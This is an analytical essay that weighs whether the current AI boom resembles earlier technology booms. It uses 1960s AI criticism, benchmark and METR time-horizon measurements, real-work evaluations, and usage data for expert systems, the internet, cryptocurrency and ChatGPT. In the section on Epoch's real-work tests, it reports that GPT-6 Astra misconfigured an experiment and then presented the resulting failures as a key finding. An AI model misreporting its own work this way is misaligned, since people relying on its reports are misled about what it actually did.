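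In Britain, the main research council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for his view of AI. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains replies from researchers. Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on a failure to appreciate the combinatorial explosion. He observed that programs did well only when their authors built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs, for example, played like experienced amateurs, and he credited their judgment of positions to the people who wrote the scoring rules.

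Lighthill admired SHRDLU but did not think its methods would extend to wider subjects. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table, and he expected a wider subject to run into the combinatorial explosion. He reached these conclusions after only two months of reading and discussion. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, says the Science Research Council was worried about the cost of new computers and may have given Lighthill strong guidance about what it expected him to find.

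Some of the criticism came from inside the field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that researchers gave to parts of their programs. Such a name assumes what the researcher is supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling the part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes two other mistakes that the paper identifies, one of them under the heading "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented".

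### The replies

John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had presented the combinatorial explosion as a new discovery, when AI researchers had known about it from the start and used heuristics to reduce it. McCarthy also thought that Lighthill had missed the point of the research, which was to study how problem solving works and not only to produce applications. But he conceded that some researchers had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics, and that inventors of general schemes such as GPS had published predictions that failed because the schemes were wrong. He also complained about papers that announced a computer had done something new without explaining how. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve substantially by 1978.

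Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus much more angrily. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus had treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantities, since a task that was too much for a computer of 1960 might be possible for a machine with a million times the capacity. Papert denied that research had stagnated. He thought that AI was maturing as aviation had, where the first pioneers built whole aeroplanes and later engineers worked on specialised problems, and that an outsider who counted only finished machines would mistake this for a standstill.

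Papert had a good example in Dreyfus's 1965 claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Within about two years, Dreyfus lost badly to a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT.

Dreyfus was wrong about the future of computer chess as well as its state at the time. He listed chess among the activities in which significant progress would require an entirely different kind of computer, perhaps one like the brain, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 was digital and relied heavily on search. Bar-Hillel also overreached when he claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example. Both men were much better at explaining why the methods of their time were failing than at predicting what computers would never do.

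### Signs that an observer could have checked

The warnings and replies suggest five signs that a method may not scale. An outsider could have looked for all of them by 1966.

| Warning sign | Evidence in the 1960s | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| The problems do not get bigger or harder | In nine years, chess programs had moved from a small board to a full one and still played poorly | 1965 |
| The builders fit the program to the demonstration | Simon's program for "highly creative" chess endings handled only attacks that kept giving check | 1965 |
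| Nobody tests it on problems the builders have not seen | Selected sentences from 1954 read better than an ordinary article translated ten years later | 1966 |
| Effort grows exponentially with the size of the problem | Each extra move multiplies the positions in chess by about 35 | 1950s |
| Nobody outside the laboratory relies on it | Experts at IBM and another computer company would not advise their employers to offer machine translation | 1966 |

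Almost every new technology starts with small problems and no customers, so finding either in the first year or two means little, though it means more after a decade of well-funded work. Exponential growth in effort as problems get larger is a stronger sign, because anyone can calculate it in advance and it explains why the other difficulties should continue. But it applies to a particular method, and a better one may avoid most of the search.

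Some of the signs were also false alarms. The first pointed to stagnation in computer chess in 1965, shortly before Greenblatt's program appeared. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, depended on large amounts of chemical knowledge entered by hand, yet Lighthill called it an excellent example of successful work. There is reason to doubt that a program fitted closely to its subject will generalise, but it may still be useful.

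### Reading the signs without hindsight

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a reader in the 1960s had to separate them from critics with much weaker arguments. One was the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unconvincing because the same reasoning would seem to rule out intelligence in a human brain too.

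Muehlhauser guesses that Dreyfus would have persuaded him in 1965, but says he might instead have assumed that the experts had found errors he could not see, lost patience with Dreyfus's loose use of words such as "digital computer", or never opened a philosopher's paper about programming. The experts' reactions would not have helped him much, because the experts mostly ignored Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did reply.

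The measurements were easier to judge than the philosophy, because comparing ALPAC's two sets of translations or working out 35^6 didn't require a theory of mind. By 1966, a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that faster computers alone would not get the methods of the day to human-level AI. That would have been a good reason to reject Simon's ten-year forecasts, but not to predict that the problems would stay unsolved for fifty years.

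In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) reviewed Lighthill's judgments and found more of them right than wrong, though he acknowledged that critics could blame some of the slow progress on Lighthill's report itself. Machine translation was one of several exceptions. By 1990 the European Commission was using a system called Systran to translate official documents, with people correcting the results. Systran drew little on AI research and relied mainly on conventional programming and ever larger dictionaries.

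Chess programs succeeded through better search and computers that had become more than a million times faster. A millionfold increase in speed lets a plain search look only about four moves further ahead, or nearly eight with ideal pruning, but a few extra moves make a chess program much stronger. Speech recognition and much better translation came later, from programs that learn from large collections of examples. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that the later breakthroughs eased the old mathematical barriers without removing them.

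Victor Yngve of MIT, whom ALPAC consulted in 1966, agreed that machine translation was useless without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be possible one day. He wrote that it required basic knowledge nobody had yet, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would get it.

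## Whether AI's measured abilities hold outside the tests

The organisers of the 1954 translation demonstration chose which sentences the machine would translate. AI developers now report most of their results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that many models attempt under the same rules. This makes it harder to present a hand-picked success as typical. But a model that does well on a benchmark may still do badly at work that nobody designed as a test.

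### How a benchmark works and how it fails

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known test of AI programming. Its 500 problems come from real open-source projects. For each one, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to fix it. The model solves the problem if the changed code passes all of a set of automated tests that the model has not seen. Its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

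In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data. The projects and their fixes are public, so a model may be able to repeat a fix from memory without being able to work one out. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited failed correct solutions, which can happen when a test checks for a detail that the problem description never mentioned. Because leaked answers raise scores while faulty tests lower them, it is hard to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

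Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to 100% that the test can't show which model is better or how much a new one has improved. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. Harder replacements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of their work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

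*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that even a benchmark without these faults may give only a ranking. A rise from 40% to 50% could be a small improvement or a huge one, depending on what the extra problems require.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

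Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and k controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2 for any k.

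Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and k = 1 fits all three results. For the one-hour tasks, p = 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80%. The model's 50% horizon is four hours, but its 80% horizon is one hour, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. The horizon is not the model's own working time, and the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

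### How fast horizons have grown

METR's first measurements, covering models from 2019 to 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

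The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the older set of tasks was nearly saturated by March. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks in that set expected to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) notes that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised its set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same.

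ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift a forecast by only about four months. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, because the times for long and short tasks would then not be comparable. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

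Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the trend for those years probably overstates their progress. The growth since then has come on tasks where difficulty does rise steadily with length.

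All these tasks involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called this an important limitation because AI's abilities vary greatly between types of work.

### Mathematics without an answer key

An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of whether a model can do more than repeat its training data, because nobody has published the answer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This means it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

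About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician or a model writes out every step, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the code states the intended problem, but they don't have to trust the author's reasoning. Papers without such code need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

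Bigger results followed on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, and the determinant can be computed quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions in Lean.

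In October, OpenAI produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, a committee of five outside experts accepted the computer-checked proof in November but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which it rests. A problem without a published answer may still have a large literature, and a model trained on all of it has a big advantage.

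Proofs like these are very strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read, because producing them would otherwise be close to impossible. They are weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI's model made reported progress on only about 9% of the problems, and a company naturally gives more publicity to what its model solved. A low success rate is understandable on problems that mathematicians had not solved either, but work such as accounting requires a higher one.

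### Results on real work

Epoch AI has tried to find out how well models do ordinary office work by giving them tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The graders use the standards they would apply to an employee, broken down into a list of requirements. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

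In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. In one task GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

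In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index evidently doesn't measure something that made a large difference to the work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

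Epoch is one small organisation, and its tasks may not resemble those of a hospital or a law firm. AI's results on those tasks have also improved quickly. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

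Programming has a similar gap, even though code can be tested by running it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for ignoring a project's conventions. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode 2.0 to grade changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. The top score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1%, for Fable 5.2.

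OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that the company's researchers give to AI agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, though the models and the ways of timing tasks differ. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

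*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison at an 80% success rate. Faisal reports Naam's time horizons on real tasks as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam estimated those longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's benchmark index; METR did not measure them. Some of the real tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible for anyone.

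Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If AI's performance on real work always lagged the tests by a factor of 33, it would reach today's test results in about 18 months at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the doubling time on the tests would be a poor guide to progress on real work. This evidence covers only four months at one company.

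### Why checkable answers make such a difference

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can cheaply score as many attempts as the developer likes. But a person scoring a choice of research direction may have to wait months, and colleagues may then disagree about whether the choice was good.

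Progress has been uneven, as this would lead us to expect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have had the same speed-up.

A checker is also useful after training. OpenAI could give a model 4,000 problems and keep the few hundred useful results because Lean can identify correct proofs without anyone reading the failures. If the model had written 4,000 business plans and 9% were good, somebody would have had to read all of them to find the good ones. Models can't yet do this reading reliably. In Epoch's tests, they preferred their own output to better human work.

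For its November update, METR added some tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. It has too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

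### What people could measure in the other booms

Investors in the 1980s had nothing like METR's chart. Companies judged an expert system on the job it was built for, such as configuring computer orders, and rarely tested it on anything else.

Internet engineers had an easier time, because they could measure a cable's capacity directly in bits per second. A cable that carried ten times as much data was ten times as good. WorldCom's false figure was about how much traffic people were sending, and the equipment itself performed as its makers had promised.

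Cryptocurrency also has measures of throughput. Bitcoin handles roughly seven transactions a second, and some newer networks handle thousands. A higher figure means that a network can handle more traffic before it slows down, but not that the technology can do a harder kind of work.

### The 1960s signs in 2026

| Warning sign | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The problems do not get bigger or harder | Absent: horizons went from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in 20 months |
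| The builders fit the program to the demonstration | Weaker: developers train heavily on the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain, but one general model can attempt thousands of different open problems |
| Nobody tests it on problems the builders have not seen | Absent in mathematics, weaker in programming, where answers have leaked |
| Effort grows exponentially with the size of the problem | Not visible in its old form |
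| Nobody outside the laboratory relies on it | Absent: Epoch, for one, uses a model for routine charts |

The fourth sign was the most convincing one in the 1960s. Suppose a language model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. A 27-hour horizon then corresponds to a chance of about 2.5% per hour, and doubling the horizon means halving that chance. Halving an error rate may take a lot of money and computing power, but there is no known reason why the amount needed must explode as it does in chess.

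The second sign deserves the most attention. Developers no longer write a special rule for each sentence, but AI is still improving fastest on problems that developers can score automatically. Assuming that it will improve as quickly on other problems would be a version of Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. Epoch's and METR's results suggest that AI is getting better at open-ended work too, but there are too few measurements so far to tell how fast.

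## Usage: trial, repeated use and use for speculation

Epoch uses a model for its charts, which is one small example of people relying on AI outside a laboratory. AI companies report user figures in the hundreds of millions, but a "user" can be someone who works with a product every day or only tried it once.

### What a user count includes

A sign-up or a sale shows only that somebody meant to try the product. Total sign-ups and sales never fall, because a person who opens an account and forgets about it is still counted. Active use is the number of people who used the product in a given week or month. Retention is the share of a group still active after a fixed time, such as a year. Intensity is how much each active user does, measured in hours, messages or money moved.

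Advertising and curiosity can raise sign-ups within days. Active use is harder to raise, although a company can define "active" loosely. Intensity of use is easy to inflate wherever software can generate the activity. To inflate retention, a company would have to keep the same people coming back for a year, which is difficult unless they get something out of it.

Active-user counts also don't show turnover. If the count is steady, it equals the number of newcomers per week multiplied by the average number of weeks they stay. A service with 100 million weekly users could have 2 million newcomers a week who stay for 50 weeks, or 20 million who stay for five. In the second case, it needs about a billion newcomers a year to keep its count steady.

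### Expert systems that worked and were abandoned

Sales of expert-system tools overstated their use. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, described the market as in its best shape for three years and forecast that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. VP-Expert, a cheap tool for building expert systems on a personal computer, had sold some 60,000 copies. But schools and people who wanted to experiment bought most of the small tools. The review estimated that several thousand small to mid-sized systems and several hundred larger ones were working, so most copies of VP-Expert can't have produced a system that anyone relied on. It acknowledged that all its figures were rough.

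In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) examined what happened to expert systems that companies had put to work. Gill tracked down an important subset of the commercial applications in a 1987 catalog by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving.

The systems had mostly not failed at their jobs. Gill concluded that missed technical or economic targets did not explain why so many were short-lived. The most important causes seemed to be managerial:

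- The intended users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The handover from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, 2002) describes an expert system that helped with product packaging. It had clear benefits, but the group stopped using it and went back to its old way of working.

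Companies also drop things that work, so abandonment is weaker evidence against a technology than it first appears. However, Gill's managerial causes are partly technical. Losing a developer ends a system only if nobody else can update its rules. DEC had 59 people maintaining its expert systems, which shows how much updating the systems needed. A program that depends on its original developers has a weakness even if it gives good answers. Managers may also prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than the system when a researcher phones to ask what went wrong.

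We also can't judge whether one third is a bad result without knowing what share of ordinary business programs from 1987 was still running in 1992.

The apparent success of the systems also depends on when survival is measured. If a third survived after five years and companies dropped them at a steady rate, they dropped about 20% of the remaining systems each year (0.8^5 is 0.33). The systems would have looked like a success after the first year, when 80% would still have been running.

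Cumulative counts do not show this decline. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, but a system described in 1987 would stay in such a count even if its owner switched it off in 1989. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney surveyed British organisations directly for *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (1997) and found very little use of the available technology.

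### Internet traffic: real growth and a false growth rate

People kept using the internet, but its traffic grew far more slowly than the doubling every 100 days that WorldCom claimed. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated the traffic on the main American networks, and Odlyzko (2002) added a figure for the end of 2001. The last column below shows what traffic would have been if it had grown at WorldCom's rate from December 1996.

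| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

By the end of 2000, the claim implied more than a thousand times the real traffic.

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew from 16.3 terabytes a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, doubling every 112 days. It then went back to doubling each year, its normal rate in the early 1990s, but people kept quoting the faster one.

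Simple arithmetic was enough to show that internet traffic could not keep doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each user would have been moving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, even with 500 million people online. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second.

The better figure was also public well before share prices peaked. In October 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year. Coffman and Odlyzko also cited an interview in which WorldCom's chief operating officer said that its internet revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of its links grew tenfold. Those two figures were hard to reconcile, because WorldCom had not cut its prices by anything like a factor of five.

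Part of the confusion came from mistaking capacity for use. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced the 100-day figure through an April 1998 US government paper to UUNET, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. He added a few days later that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity.

Capacity can grow much faster than use. In May 1998, JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. JANET announced in a press release that afternoon traffic already exceeded 80 of the available 90 megabits per second. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On weekdays the link went from nearly 60% full to about 35%.

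The demand was still real. Traffic roughly doubled again in 2001, while internet companies were going bankrupt. By then, people who had gone online mainly because it was fashionable, or because they owned the shares, would have had good reason to lose interest. Investors who looked at traffic could have concluded that people would keep using the internet.

### Cryptocurrency: holding, trading and paying

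Anyone can see every transfer on a public blockchain, the shared record on which most cryptocurrencies run, but the record does not show why somebody moved the money. The reason matters when measuring usage, because buying a coin to resell it and paying for groceries with it both count as use.

The Federal Reserve's *Banking* (2026), part of its annual survey of American households, separates the two. It gives these shares of adults for each year:

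| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or held cryptocurrency as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Bought something or made a payment with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Sent money to friends or family with it | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The share of adults holding cryptocurrency fell after prices crashed in 2022 and recovered after they rose again, but the share paying with it hardly changed. Even that share is a generous measure of use, because it counts anyone who paid with cryptocurrency once in the past year. In a separate 2024 survey that the Federal Reserve cites, only 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month, while 83% had paid with cash. Among the few who used it for transactions, the most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it. Cryptocurrency seems more useful to people without a bank account, 6%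 of whom made transactions with it.

Saving is arguably a legitimate use, as it is for gold. But a survey can't distinguish a saver from someone waiting for a higher price, so holding an asset is poor evidence of either genuine use or speculation.

Crypto trading volume is a worse measure of use, because much of it was fake. In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, so volume rises without any change in ownership. Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for such trades on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Their main estimate assumes that people tend to trade round amounts, while programs that generate fake trades usually pick random sizes. They measured the ratio of unrounded to round trades on regulated exchanges, and treated unrounded trades above that ratio on unregulated exchanges as fake.

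Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulated exchanges have three unrounded trades for every round one. If an unregulated exchange reports 100 round trades and 900 unrounded ones, 300 of the unrounded trades fit that ratio and the other 600, or 60% of all trades, look fake. Cong and colleagues estimated that fake trades made up an average of 77.5% of volume on the unregulated exchanges. At that rate, reported volume is more than four times genuine volume.

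The estimate would be too high if honest traders who use automated programs prefer unregulated exchanges. But those exchanges also had abnormal patterns in the first digits of trade sizes and in the frequency of very large trades, and the regulated ones did not. They also had a clear motive to fake trades, because an exchange whose reported volume was 70% fake ranked about 46 places higher on a popular comparison site, where new customers would see it.

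The best case for real use is stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, so people don't buy them hoping for a large price rise. Reported transactions reach up to $35 trillion a year, but McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* estimates that actual payments came to about $390 billion in 2025. The rest was mainly trading, companies moving funds between their own accounts, and automated activity. Actual payments were about 1% of the reported total and 0.02% of all payments worldwide.

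The total more than doubled from 2024, and payments between businesses, the largest part, rose more than eightfold to $226 billion. Businesses that pay foreign suppliers this way can avoid slow and expensive bank transfers, so they have a good reason to keep doing it. Most of the money came from Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, so it is too early to say how widely the practice will spread.

The 2026 figures still show a wide gap between stablecoin activity and payments. An April briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, estimates that people use less than 1% of stablecoins for payments. Visa recorded $4.6 trillion of stablecoin transactions over 30 days, but $1.1 trillion after removing bots and internal transfers, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion*. Even the lower figure is more than 30 times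 the average monthly stablecoin payments that McKinsey found for 2025.

### How many people use AI, and how often

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that it reached 800 million weekly users in October 2025, 900 million in February 2026 and a billion by the end of July. OpenAI had planned to reach a billion sooner, and *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (The Express Tribune, 2026) attributes the delay to growing competition. Some of the people missing from OpenAI's count may have been using other chatbots.

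*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September. It had taken five months to grow from 900 million to 1 billion, then two months to add another 200 million. Students returning from their holidays might explain some of that jump. All these figures come from OpenAI, which decides what counts as an active user.

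The weekly figures also give some evidence of retention. Between late February and early December 2026, ChatGPT had at least 900 million users a week for about 40 weeks, assuming the number never dipped below that, which makes 36 billion "user-weeks". About six billion people use the internet. If all of them had tried ChatGPT in that period, they would have used it in six different weeks on average. If two billion had tried it, the average would be 18 weeks. Duplicate accounts would lower these averages somewhat, but people who try it once and leave cannot account for such a large total. The test is still crude, because it cannot show whether someone who joined in 2023 still uses ChatGPT.

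Some people use AI far more than others. In July 2025, OpenAI counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million people, or roughly 26 each. A few people sending hundreds of messages and many sending two or three could produce an average like this.

AI companies also report tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Token counts have the same weakness as blockchain volumes, because software produces most of the activity. A model that reasons at length before answering can use ten times as many tokens on the same question, and an agent left to work overnight can use millions. Traffic volume was a poor guide to value in telecommunications too. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that at the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much traffic as the internet, yet customers spent about twice as much on them as on internet access.

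Business adoption looks much lower in surveys than in company announcements. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than two million business customers. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. Under 4% said yes in autumn 2023, and about 9% in mid-2025. The respondents are not selling AI, which is an advantage over company announcements. But the survey gives a small shop the same weight as a large employer, so it is a poor guide to the share of workers who use AI, and managers may not know whether their staff use it.

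### Free users and the subsidy objection

In December 2026 OpenAI said that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February OpenAI had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. If the December figure includes both groups, paying users grew by about 70% in nine months, while weekly users grew by a third. About 8% of users now pay, up from 6–7%.

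Sceptics object that this use is subsidized. Most users pay nothing, and even heavy users who subscribe can cost the company more than their subscriptions bring in. Perhaps people would stop if they had to pay the full cost.

Some people who use chatbots for free would surely stop if they had to pay, but a low price is not enough to make people come back. Many employees in Gill's study stopped using expert systems that their employers had already bought. Using a chatbot also takes time, and people who get nothing from it can easily do something else. Paying users are better evidence, because they could have used the free version and evidently thought the paid one was worth the price.

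The objection is much stronger against measures of intensity. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for another hour of use, so they have no reason to skip tasks that are barely worth doing. If the company charged for every request instead, it might lose only a few users but process far fewer tokens. We will not know how much people would use AI at full cost until companies charge it, and the cost of an answer may fall before then.

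### Which measure separates the five booms

| Boom | Headline figure | Repeated use for the product's own purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 1960s | Almost none | Very little outside laboratories |
| Expert systems | 60,000 copies of one tool | About a third of early systems still thriving after five years |
| Internet | Traffic "doubling every 100 days" | Traffic doubling every year, including after the crash |
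| Cryptocurrency | Up to $35 trillion a year in stablecoin transfers | 2% of American adults pay with it; business payments small but growing fast |
| AI, 2020s | 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT | Over 100 million paying users; no five-year record yet |

Headline usage figures were impressive in every boom that had customers, so they hardly help tell a real boom from a mania. Repeated use of a product for its intended purpose separates the two best. A rising price gives people a reason to buy and hold a coin, and fashion gives a company a reason to buy a software tool, but neither gives anyone much reason to keep using a product that doesn't help them. The measure works even better if it covers a period of falling prices, as it does for the internet in 2001.

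By this standard, the present AI boom looks much more like the internet than like cryptocurrency. The comparison with expert systems is less settled. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and most companies have had their AI tools for less time than that. Even if businesses were dropping these tools as quickly as they dropped expert systems, about two thirds of those bought in late 2024 would still be in use today.

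## Whether use raises output

People sometimes keep using a tool because it makes their work more pleasant, even if they produce no more with it. Labour productivity measures what they produce, as the value of a company's or country's output divided by the hours worked. A firm whose staff produce $10 million of goods in 200,000 hours has labour productivity of $50 an hour.

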